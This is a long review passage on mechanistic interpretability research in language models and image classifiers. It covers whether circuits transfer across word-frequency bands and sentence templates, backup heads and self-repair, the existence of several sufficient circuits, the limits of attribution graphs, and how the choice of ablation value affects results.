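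One large gap is not visible in the averages. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two lower-frequency bands reached 92% on higher-frequency words, while circuits from the higher bands reached only 72% on lower-frequency words. Circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for common words, which would explain the difference. The gap may not reflect specialised mechanisms, but the circuit for common words alone would still be an incomplete account of how the model handles rare ones.

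To look for a common mechanism, Bayat Makou and colleagues counted how many of the five conditions each edge appeared in. The edges that appeared in at least three recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring an edge to appear in all five was too strict, and in Pythia-1.4B the edges that did so recovered only 14%. Even so, they involved a disproportionate number of the heads that earlier research had linked to copying.

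They also report that adding a band's "specific" edges to this stricter core raised accuracy on other bands 81–97% as much as on the band the edges came from. The test probably added every edge outside the core, although the description implies that it added only edges that appear in one condition. The gains on a band's own words equal the entire gap between the core and the full circuit, and the paper elsewhere reports that edges unique to one condition add almost nothing. If so, the test supports the claim that whole circuits transfer, but not the claim that edges unique to one band help all bands.

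Circuits had a small advantage on their own condition, 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, which was statistically significant in all five models. It was no longer significant when the researchers set the excluded edges to zero or to an average instead of to values from corrupted prompts. They take this as a sign that the advantage came from the ablation method. However, setting edges to zero reduced the larger models almost to chance, and using averages left the core close to zero in those models, so neither test could easily have detected a small difference.

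Bayat Makou and colleagues also used interchange interventions, swapping the residual stream at the last token between prompts with words from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in activation at least 94% of the time, whether or not the bands matched. They made these swaps at the layer where swapping worked best, usually near the end of the network. By then the stream may already contain the answer, so the result shows that the models store answers in the same form for common and rare words, but reveals less about how they reached those answers.

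### A check that the tests can detect a difference

A transfer test proves nothing if it can never fail, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of each prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or give an answer memorised during training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, removing attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and removing MLP layers did the reverse, so the two rules depended on different parts of the model.

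The same procedure found the difference on these six models. Circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21. Adding the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The copying results are therefore less likely to come from tests that can't detect different mechanisms. But copying a word is extremely different from recalling a memorised answer. Two ways of finding the subject of a sentence might use many of the same heads and be much harder to distinguish.

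The researchers repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, using prompts with a noun of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. They varied the frequency of the nouns and kept the sentence structure fixed. The edges shared by most conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy, and circuits transferred broadly between frequency bands. Only Pythia-410M showed a statistically reliable advantage for a circuit on its own band, and it was 1.9 percentage points. Unlike on the copying task, circuits for rare words were not consistently larger.

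### Why the test has to work edge by edge

The result of a transfer test depends on which edges keep their clean values. In edge-level evaluation, only the edges in the circuit do. Source-level evaluation is more lenient because it keeps the clean values of all a component's outgoing edges if at least one of them is in the circuit. For example, if only one of a head's 40 outgoing edges is in the circuit, the other 39 also keep their clean values, even though the search removed them.

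Bayat Makou and colleagues compared edge-level and source-level tests on the edges that appeared in all five copying conditions. For Pythia-1.4B, these edges gave 12% accuracy in the edge-level test and about 97% in the source-level test. This difference of 85 percentage points was the largest of any model; the smallest was 22. A source-level test restores so much of the network that it could make almost any circuit appear to transfer.

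Wu and colleagues evaluated their circuits edge by edge, so this problem does not explain their results. The discovery methods may explain some of the difference, since Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC for their main experiments. When they tried EAP-IG with as many edges as ACDC, its circuits recovered only 2–15% of the accuracy of the models with more than 160 million parameters. Larger EAP-IG circuits worked better, but their advantage on their own band was still at most 4.6 percentage points.

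### One small circuit on several kinds of sentence

Neither study systematically tested transfer between templates. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) came closer in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They looked for a subject-verb agreement circuit in Pythia-1B, using only prompts with a prepositional phrase, such as "The key to the cabinet". Their circuit has 18 MLP neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons process whether the subject is singular or plural, the head carries that information to the end of the prompt, and the other eight neurons help choose the verb.

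The researchers measured the circuit's necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears when they replace the circuit's activations with averages. On the original sentences, this preference fell from 3.48 to 0.76, measured as a difference in log probability, so necessity was (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48, or 78%. Sufficiency tests whether the circuit can change the verb. The researchers replaced the circuit's activations with those from a matching sentence whose subject was plural instead of singular, or the reverse, and the preference went from 3.48 to −2.29. Changing the subject itself would have taken it to −3.48, so sufficiency was (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48), or 83%.

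They then ran the same tests on other kinds of sentence without changing the circuit.

| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase (used to find the circuit) | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing between subject and verb | 67% | 78% |
| Natural sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

This is good evidence that the circuit is not specific to one template. The researchers could also control the verb in one kind of sentence using the circuit's activations from another kind, although activations from the simplest sentences worked poorly. The circuit failed on templates with an added adverb.

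Yao and colleagues do not claim that the mechanism they found is complete. They chose some of the neurons by hand, and another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number. Their results are compatible with a central route shared by many sentences and other parts that vary by template.

They also followed the model through its training. Agreement was already 99% accurate at step 2,000, when two attention heads carried most of the information about grammatical number. By step 18,000 a different head had become the most important, although accuracy stayed high. Ablating and swapping the heads' activations had different effects at different stages, which shows that the network itself had changed and that different circuits can do the same task.

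### What each design can establish

| | Wu and colleagues | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Yao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they varied | Template | Word frequency | Template |
| Comparison of circuits | Almost no overlap between two template groups in GPT-2 small | Overlap of 0.37–0.76 between bands on the copying task | One circuit throughout |
| Transfer tests | One pair of prompts | Every circuit on every condition | One circuit on four other kinds of sentence |

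The first two studies are compatible. Copying a rare word takes the same steps as copying a common one, so there is little reason to expect different mechanisms, whereas a new template can change where the relevant word is and what stands between it and the answer. The closest Bayat Makou and colleagues came to changing the template was removing the ten words between the target and the repeated sequence. In Pythia-160M, the circuit for the original prompts reached 89% on the shorter ones, and the circuit for the shorter prompts reached 80% on the originals, although the two circuits' overlap was only 0.54. However, the rule for finding the answer had not changed.

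The studies also test different claims. Wu and colleagues ask which edges matter most on each prompt, while a transfer test checks whether a set of edges is enough to produce the right answer. If a network has several routes to the same output, a circuit from one template may work on another even though the full network normally uses a different route there. Successful transfer shows that either circuit can produce the output, but not that the network handled both prompts in the same way.

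People also use "mechanism" to mean either the steps of an algorithm or the particular parts of the network that carry them out. Two sets of heads that carry the subject's number to the verb can be one mechanism in the first sense, but they are two in the second. Knowing the algorithm is enough to predict which verb the model will produce. Controlling the verb by changing a head requires knowing which parts the network uses on that prompt.

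### Circuits that stay the same when the examples change

Variation that comes from the discovery method is easier to reduce than differences within the network. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running the search at least three times on different samples and keeping the edges that appear in most of the results. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turn a similar idea into a mathematical guarantee that works with any discovery algorithm:

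1. Make many smaller datasets by randomly dropping examples from the original.
2. Run the discovery algorithm on each and count how often it selects each component.
3. Include a component if it was selected more often than a threshold τ, such as 95% of the time, and exclude it if it was left out that often.
4. Make no decision about the rest, and leave them out of the final circuit.

The decisions in step 3 then stay the same, with high confidence, after any r changes to the original dataset. A change means adding, removing or replacing one example. If p is the probability of dropping an example in step 1, then

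r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, this gives 0.598 / 0.105, or about 5.7, so the decisions hold under any five changes. Raising τ strengthens the guarantee but leaves more components undecided.

The method also improved the circuits. On image recognition, Anani and colleagues report up to 56% higher accuracy on unusual kinds of images, with up to 41% fewer neurons. Their circuit for recognising an African crocodile kept neurons that respond to teeth and left out neurons that respond to birds, which presumably appeared in some of the photographs. On language tasks in GPT-2 small, including IOI, the circuits had up to 80% fewer edges and were at least as accurate.

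The guarantee does not cover rephrasing, because putting 1,000 prompts into a new template changes all 1,000 examples, not just five. Better performance on unusual images is an encouraging experimental result, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. A stable circuit could also combine the mechanisms for two templates, since random samples of a mixed dataset will usually contain both templates.

### An experiment that could settle the question

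The most useful next experiment would apply the transfer tests of Bayat Makou and colleagues to the templates that gave the most dissimilar circuits in GPT-2 small. It would need four steps:

1. Find several circuits for each template, using separate samples of prompts.
2. Test every circuit on every template, edge by edge. For comparison, also record the score with no circuit active and with a random circuit of the same size.
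3. Remove each template's circuit from the full model and check whether the model can still handle the other templates.
4. Swap the activation that carries the subject's number from a prompt in one template into a prompt in another, and check whether the verb changes accordingly.

If circuits transferred as well between templates as between samples of the same template, the low overlap would mostly be due to the discovery method. If they transferred only within a template, and removing one template's circuit left the others working, the network would be using different parts for different templates.

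The swap in step 4 is needed because a failed transfer is ambiguous. A circuit found on "The teachers the parent" may lack the edges that carry information forward from an earlier noun, since that prompt doesn't need them. It would then fail on the prompt about the senators even if the model represents number the same way on both prompts and uses the same neurons to choose the verb. A successful swap would show that the two prompts share at least this later part of the mechanism. In the removal test, researchers would also have to hold any backup heads at their normal values.

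The same experiment should include sentences not generated from a template. Yao and colleagues used 80 from Wikipedia, and their circuit did almost as well on these as on the sentences used to find it. That result weakens the claim that every new wording may need a new circuit, at least for agreement in Pythia-1B. GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, may still rely on separate circuits for different templates.

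## When several mechanisms could produce the same behaviour

Consider a network with one input, two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x)

h2 = ReLU(x − h1)

y = h1 + h2

ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. When x = 1, h1 is 1, h2 is ReLU(1 − 1) = 0, and y is 1. If a researcher removes h1 by setting it to 0, h2 becomes ReLU(1 − 0) = 1, so y is still 1.

| Experiment at x = 1 | h1 | h2 | y | What it shows |
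|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the ordinary run | 1 | 0 | 1 | h1 supplied the whole output |
| Remove h1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | The network could do without h1 |
| Remove h2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | The network could do without h2 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 | The network needed one of the two |

All four results are true. They seem to conflict only if someone takes the second row to mean that h1 did nothing, or the first row to mean that the network couldn't have produced the behaviour without h1.

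Even tracing every possible input wouldn't reveal the backup, because h2 is never active. If x is positive, h1 equals x and cancels it in h2, and if x is negative, h2 is 0 anyway.

### Pre-emption

Philosophers call this pre-emption, where one cause produces an effect that a backup would otherwise have produced, as with the two fires. In another standard example, a trainee assassin shoots the victim while a supervisor is ready to fire if the trainee hesitates.

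David Lewis dealt with cases like the assassin's in his 1973 theory of causation by looking for a chain of events in which each depends on the one before. The supervisor has stood down once the bullet is in the air, so the death depends on the bullet, which depends on the trainee. The trainee's shot is therefore a cause even though the death doesn't depend on it directly.

Timing matters in a network too, because only components that compute later can respond to an ablation. If h1 reached the output through a relay unit that h2 didn't read, removing the relay would reduce y to 0. Researchers can do something similar in a transformer by path patching only a head's direct route to the logits. This keeps the backups at their ordinary values, as in the test for actual causation.

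In overdetermination, unlike pre-emption, two causes both act and either would have been enough, as when two marksmen hit the victim at the same time. A trace would show both causes acting.

### Self-repair in language models

The backup name mover heads that Wang and colleagues found in 2022 were an early example of compensation in a language model. In 2023, McGrath and co-authors reported a similar effect between whole layers of DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B. When they removed one attention layer, a later one compensated, which they called the hydra effect. A layer's direct contribution to the logits could therefore be much larger than how much the output dropped when they removed it.

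*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap for the name movers in GPT-2 small. Removing the three main ones reduced the right name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Also holding the backups at their ordinary outputs reduced the lead by another 0.57, leaving the right name about 1.7 logits ahead on average. The name movers caused part of the lead, but showing that they caused all of it would require holding other components fixed too.

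Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, break the compensation into parts:

fall in lead = contribution removed − suppression released − extra from other components − effect of normalisation

In the two-unit network, this is 0 = 1 − 0 − 1 − 0. Suppression comes from heads that lower the score of the name the model is about to output. When the heads that retrieve the name stop working, the suppressing heads have less to suppress, which offsets some of the damage. Removing ten retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, led to a total compensation of 0.97 logits. Reduced suppression supplied 0.32 of this and other components 0.51.

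Gupta and colleagues also removed similar amounts of direct contribution from six Pythia models. They then repeated the experiment while holding selected backup heads and the suppression heads at their ordinary outputs.

| Model | Contribution removed | Fall in lead | Fall in lead, responses blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
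| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smaller models, removing the heads slightly increased the lead, so ordinary ablation would make them look useless or harmful. In the three larger ones, the lead fell by more than half of what the heads had contributed. One reason is that the smallest model had 1.1 logits of suppression to release and the largest only 0.2. Ablation may therefore be less misleading in larger models, at least on IOI sentences, the only ones the study used. With the responses blocked, the loss at 2.8B was twice the direct contribution, which suggests that other components also relied on the removed heads.

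### Was the backup active all along?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that components don't switch on when another fails. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the verdict. The researchers changed these core neurons gradually, from their value on a true statement to their value on a matching false one, or the reverse, and measured how much each later unit supported the right verdict. Over this range, they found that

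contribution = own + γ · λ

where λ is 1 in the unaltered model, 0 at the midpoint and −1 when the core neurons have the opposite statement's values. "Own" is the part of the unit's contribution that doesn't depend on the core neurons.

Suppose a unit has an own value of 1 and a γ of −3. Its contribution is −2 in the unaltered model, 1 at the midpoint and 4 at the other end. The unit responds to the core neurons in the same way throughout, and its contribution counts against the verdict in the unaltered model. To a researcher who compared only the two ends, the change would look like a backup mechanism switching on.

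Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units and found a reliable slope in 68, of which 52 had a negative γ. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at two other values fairly well, whereas a unit that switched on only after a certain amount of damage would give a flat line followed by a rise. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten IOI heads they could test also followed a straight line, all with a negative slope.

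A straight line shows that a unit responds gradually, but not that it was active beforehand. In the two-unit network, h2 rises in a straight line as h1 falls, yet it contributes nothing on an ordinary run. The backup heads in GPT-2 small were already partly active before the ablation. Together they contributed 0.57 logits towards the right name, about a third of their contribution afterwards.

### Two subgraphs with few shared edges

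Backups concern what happens after damage. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim, closer to overdetermination, that several mechanisms for the same task are active in an undamaged model.

Researchers gave every edge in GPT-2 small an adjustable switch and trained the switches to find a small subgraph that could do the IOI task with every other edge set to zero. The training also favoured subgraphs whose removal would break the rest of the model. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges. The two subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each put the right name ahead of the wrong one on every test sentence. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either.

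Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance, but it was twice the roughly 46 edges that two random subgraphs of these sizes would share. The subgraphs also had many more components in common than edges, but most of their edges differed. When the researchers ran 20 searches with the penalty, only 11 edges appeared in every result.

The two subgraphs do not behave like independent routes in the full model. Removing the first subgraph leaves 1,193 of the second's 1,289 edges in place, along with about 30,000 others, yet accuracy falls to 46%, slightly worse than guessing. Either the second subgraph needs the 96 shared edges, or the other 30,000 edges interfere with it. In either case, the second subgraph can't take over from the first the way the backup heads take over from the name movers.

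### Three edges that solve most of the task

Chen and colleagues started from the 11 common edges and found three that together got 86.7% of the sentences right. They form a path from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to a single attention head in the eleventh layer, and from that head to the output.

The head is one of the negative name movers in the 2022 circuit, which normally lower the right answer's score. This suggests how such a small subgraph can succeed. With no input to its query or key, the head spreads its attention evenly over the sentence and lowers a name's score each time it appears. John appears twice and Mary once, so John's score falls further, leaving Mary with the higher score. In the full model, the same head attends mainly to Mary and lowers her score. If this explanation is right, the three edges solve the task by a method that the full model doesn't use.

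Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. If the edges mattered only because they form a single path, removing one would break the path and removing a second would have no further effect. So they must also do something outside this path.

Chen and colleagues conclude that none of the three edges is indispensable. But when they prohibited all three, their search found no subgraph that could do the whole IOI task well. The search succeeded only when they separated the sentences by the order of the names. This makes the task much easier, because if the right answer is always the first name in the sentence, a subgraph can output that name without checking which name occurs twice.

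### How the test affects the number of answers

A search that finds circuits by training can exploit whatever happens to work in the unnatural states that zero ablation creates. In Chen and colleagues' comparisons, ACDC's results were much less consistent with zero ablation than with values from corrupted prompts. They ran ACDC several times, changing only the order in which it examined the heads of a layer. When excluded edges took values from corrupted prompts, 29% of all the edges found appeared in every circuit, compared with 4% when those edges were set to zero.

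Stricter definitions of success also reduced the variety among circuits but didn't eliminate it. With another search method, the overlap between the two least similar IOI circuits was 0.06 when the search rewarded only the right answer, and 0.34 when it rewarded matching the full model's probabilities for every token.

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. GPT-2 small has more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible subgraphs with 1,200 edges. If there are more subgraphs than distinguishable outputs, at least two subgraphs must give nearly the same output. With enough subgraphs, some pair with nearly the same output will also share few edges. If both stay close enough to the full model's logits, they will make the same predictions as the full model.

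The counting argument proves only that two subgraphs agree with each other, and both could be wrong. The proof assumes that they also agree with the full model and that the effects of edges add up. The second assumption is doubtful when a researcher removes 96% of the edges. The theorem makes multiple circuits plausible, but the searches are stronger evidence that they exist.

These searches show that many subgraphs of GPT-2 small are sufficient for IOI when the rest of the model is switched off. They don't show that the intact model uses each subgraph as a separate mechanism.

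### Counting every explanation of a small network

A search of GPT-2 can only sample the possible explanations, but Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to check nearly all of them. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, and then looked for explanations in two ways.

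In the first search, they ran every possible circuit by itself and kept the 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, so that the gates' values always matched the neurons' activations. The circuits averaged 536 such readings each, or 45,543 in total.

An invented neuron shows why there are so many:

| Inputs | Activation | Read as 1 if above 0.3 | Read as 1 if above 0.7 |
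|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron is an OR gate with the lower threshold and an AND gate with the higher one. Later neurons might respond to either distinction or to both.

The second search started with algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched their steps. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Méloux and colleagues tested one algorithm of each kind, out of 56 that a network of this depth could compute. Both reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, and there were 159 different ways to match them to the network, so testing interventions as well as outputs still left more than one explanation.

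Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and neurons from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline stopped being significant after four gates.

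Language models are far larger than these networks and perform far more tasks, so the two trends point in opposite directions. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers were still tiny and the network had only one task. XOR also has just four combinations of inputs, so an explanation has far fewer chances to fail than it would on the sentences a language model might receive.

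### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Some of the 45,543 readings may be compatible. The invented neuron's activations distinguish whether at least one input is on and also whether both are, so the OR and AND readings can each be true of them. The readings conflict when someone claims that the network computes XOR by using one distinction and ignoring the other.

Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic reply, that an explanation only needs to predict or control the network well enough for some purpose. Physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Similarly, if two circuits made the same predictions about every possible intervention, it would be hard to say why the choice between them mattered.

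The circuits in these studies don't agree to that extent. Someone who regards Chen and colleagues' first subgraph as the mechanism will expect cutting one of its edges to harm performance, while someone who prefers the second may expect no effect. At most one of them will be right about a given edge in the full model. The pragmatic reply therefore works only when people say which predictions they need. Either subgraph is adequate for predicting which name GPT-2 small will give the higher probability on sentences like those in the test, but the choice between them matters when deciding which edge to cut.

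Another response is to require more of an explanation than simplicity, since the simplest circuit may be only one neuron smaller than the next, and several may tie. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for every part of the network and give a causal reason for any part it leaves out. This would count against a circuit that works alone if the explanation omits how the rest of the network affects the circuit's inputs. They also recommend testing an explanation against several criteria, although they don't show that any set of criteria would leave exactly one explanation.

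### What a trace settles

A trace avoids part of the problem because it describes what happened on one run rather than which subgraph could have produced the output. Each edge carries one particular value on that run, so a trace can measure how much each edge in Chen and colleagues' two subgraphs contributed without choosing between the subgraphs.

As with the adding network, though, we can't tell from a trace what an activation represents. An activation of 0.5 in the invented neuron could mean "OR is true" or "AND is false".

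A trace can also miss a backup. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can match an irrelevant unit in its activation, in its effect when removed alone, and in how sensitive the output is to it. Their method removes the main components and looks for units whose own removal then matters more. In the two-unit network, removing h2 has no effect while h1 is intact, but changes the output by 1 once h1 has been removed. When they applied the method to GPT-2 small, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. On other mechanisms, the rankings agreed only weakly with the amount of repair each head provided, with an average rank correlation of 0.12.

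The proof doesn't rule out finding backups in other data from an ordinary run. In the two-unit network, h2 receives +1 from x and −1 from h1, so a trace that included the inputs to inactive units would show h1 holding h2 at zero. Attribution graphs include only active features, so they omit such units. The weights also provide clues. In Ahmad and colleagues' four models, later units tended to respond more strongly when what they read more closely matched what the core neurons write, with a rank correlation of 0.55 to 0.82. The match did not predict whether a unit would compensate for a change in the core neurons or add to it, so finding the backups among these units would still take an intervention.

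## What each method leaves out

An attribution graph leaves out more than dormant backups. Its attention patterns are frozen, so it shows what information moved from one token to another but not why. On some prompts, the reason is most of what a reader would want to know. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Its graph has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, from which we learn little more than that the word was already in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues say that this gap makes their graphs essentially useless in many cases.

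### Why attention went where it did

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method. They write the residual streams at the receiving token and at the token a head reads from as sums of features, so the head's attention score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

score = sum over pairs (i, j) of (a_i · a_j · v_iᵀ Ω v_j) + terms for biases and errors

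Feature i is active at the receiving token and feature j at the other token. Each feature has an activation a and a direction v, and Ω is the head's query-key matrix. In an invented example, the score between the second "Aunt" and the first "Sally" is 4.0. The feature pair "expecting a relative's name" and "name of an aunt or uncle" contributes 3.0 of this, so it is the main reason the score is high.

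Kamath and colleagues also had to work out which heads carried each edge. Information can pass between features several layers apart through a huge number of chains of heads. They therefore trained a sparse autoencoder at every layer, which splits the residual stream into features instead of imitating the MLP layers. Each edge then spans a single layer, so they can divide it among individual heads.

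On the prompt about Aunt Sally, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from these heads' input at "Sally", Haiku stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts. The researchers had to change roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many when they froze the other heads' attention, which suggests that later heads had been compensating.

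Asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, Haiku answers "Yes"; asked whether it is red, it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues found that some attention heads attend from the color word to "banana" when the two fit together, and others do so when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence that the model recalls the right color and compares it with the one in the question, as one might expect.

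Where a head attends depends on how the scores of all the tokens compare, but the extension can't yet automatically identify why the head ignored the other tokens. Its edges through the MLP layers are also no longer linear, so they may hold only very close to the original prompt. Still, frozen attention is a limit of present tools, not of tracing, because the model computes its attention from activations that researchers can record on a single run. ACC++ already explains attention in smaller models.

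### Inactive features and absent concepts

Attribution graphs include only active features, but a feature can matter because something kept it inactive. In Haiku, for example, features for familiar people suppress features that mean roughly "can't answer". Ameisen and colleagues found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", and looking at features that were active on either prompt. They also suggest searching for features that would become active after a single ablation.

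Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in image classifiers in *What is Missing?*. They say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers the neuron's activation. In one experiment, they trained a tiny network to classify images by whether they contained a green pixel. Red and blue pixels raised the network's "no green" output, and green pixels lowered it. When they applied a standard attribution method to an image without green, it highlighted the red and blue pixels, although these appeared equally often in both classes.

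One proposed change to standard methods is to explain the "no green" score on an image that does contain green, where the green pixel shows up as negative evidence. The other is to search for the image patches that lower a neuron's activation most, instead of those that raise it most.

To test the second idea on larger networks, they took the 100 images that most strongly activated each neuron or channel in the last layer before the classifier. They then pasted a small patch into a random corner of each image and measured the average activation.

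| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

Random patches had little effect, so covering part of the image does not fully explain the drop in the last column. The drop was large in the two convolutional networks and much smaller in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Some of the drop is expected, since the researchers chose these patches for their low activation.

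The absence of a feature also matters when people try to remove a bias. Hesse and colleagues trained models on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a colorful patch next to it. They penalized one model for using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. It still classified only 17% of malignant lesions with a patch correctly, apparently because it had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Penalizing that as well raised the figure to 43%, but the model got 88% right without a patch, so much of the shortcut seems to have survived. Hesse and colleagues say that penalizing both removes the bias, because on images without patches the model matched one trained on unbiased data.

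Present tools leave out suppressed features, though a graph could include an inactive feature along with the inputs that suppressed it. Absent concepts are harder to include. If a classifier recognizes an Irish setter partly because the picture contains no spaniel's snout, nothing in the picture corresponds to that snout. Finding out that its absence mattered requires another image, real or artificial, so an explanation based on one input alone can't show it. Hesse and colleagues leave language models to future work.

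### Error terms

A trace stops at the error corrections, which contain whatever a transcoder fails to reconstruct. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which Haiku refuses a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost every node on the scrambled words is an error node, so the graph can't show what triggered the refusal.

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) tested what happens to a graph when the model's knowledge changes. They used MEMIT, a method that alters MLP weights in several layers, to give Gemma-2 2B a new "fact", such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They compared the graphs from before and after each edit, using the same transcoder for both. Over 20 edits, the median replacement score on the edited prompts fell by about 0.3, but the median completeness score fell by only about 0.06. On prompts about neighboring facts, neither score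 changed much.

The two scores can differ. Suppose a path has five steps, and features supply 90% of the input at each step.

| | Completeness (average of the steps) | Replacement (product of the steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.90 | 0.9⁵ = 0.59 |
| One step falls to 50% | 0.82 | 0.9⁴ × 0.5 = 0.33 |

This leaves out weighting by influence, but it shows why one badly reconstructed step can break the path back to the prompt even though most of the graph looks well explained.

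Friedman and Song infer that the error nodes absorbed what the edit had changed. That is plausible, since the transcoder had learned to imitate the original MLP layers, but their only evidence was the two overall scores. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, features for Rome, Italy and Roman history appeared in the new graph, although its replacement score was only 0.49. A graph can therefore show sensible consequences of a change while the change itself is hidden in the error nodes. Training the transcoder further on the edited model didn't restore the score, but they used general text, which would rarely have involved the edited fact.

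Better transcoders should reduce these reconstruction errors. Tracing the MLP neurons directly, as ADAG does, avoids them, but the neurons are harder to interpret. For now the best safeguard is to report the replacement score as well as the completeness score, and not to interpret a graph whose important paths end in error nodes.

### What both inputs have in common

Counterfactual methods have a different weakness. Patching misses whatever the two runs share. In edge attribution patching, the formula gives a score of exactly 0 to any activation that is the same on both inputs.

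The table compares the sentence about John and Mary with two possible corruptions. One makes Mary the giver. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* describes the other, which uses three unrelated names.

| | John and Mary, John gave | John and Mary, Mary gave | Gary and Nora, Naomi gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should a name come next? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does a name occur twice? | Yes | Yes | No |
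| Which one is repeated? | The first | The second | Neither |
| Names in the sentence | John, Mary | John, Mary | Gary, Nora, Naomi |

A head that detects only that some name has occurred twice does the same thing whether John or Mary is the giver. If the corrupted input is the sentence where Mary is the giver, patching that head has no effect, so a researcher would leave it out of the circuit. Patching with the sentence about Gary, Nora and Naomi, where no name repeats, would reveal the head. But that sentence also changes every name, so patching would identify heads that only carry the names too.

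The benchmark that Arad and colleagues used assigns one fixed corruption to each prompt. This makes comparisons between methods fair, but the methods may all miss the same parts. Researchers can address this by using several corruptions and stating what each one leaves unchanged. For example, neither corruption in the table can reveal what makes the model expect a name. To find that, a researcher could end the sentence with "John opened a very big".

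Using more corruptions can't remove the problem entirely, because any two inputs have something in common. The limit is inherent in explaining what made the difference, since such an explanation always depends on what the alternative was. A trace needs no alternative, which is why the graph for Michael Jordan's sport could show the contribution of the words "plays" and "sport".

### What replaces a removed part

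Ablation also depends on which value replaces the original. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average over many inputs and its difference from that average on the current input. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the difference. Suppose the output averages 10 and is 10.5 on the current input. Zero ablation changes it by −10.5 and mean ablation by −0.5. Resampling a value of 9.2 from another input changes it by −1.3.

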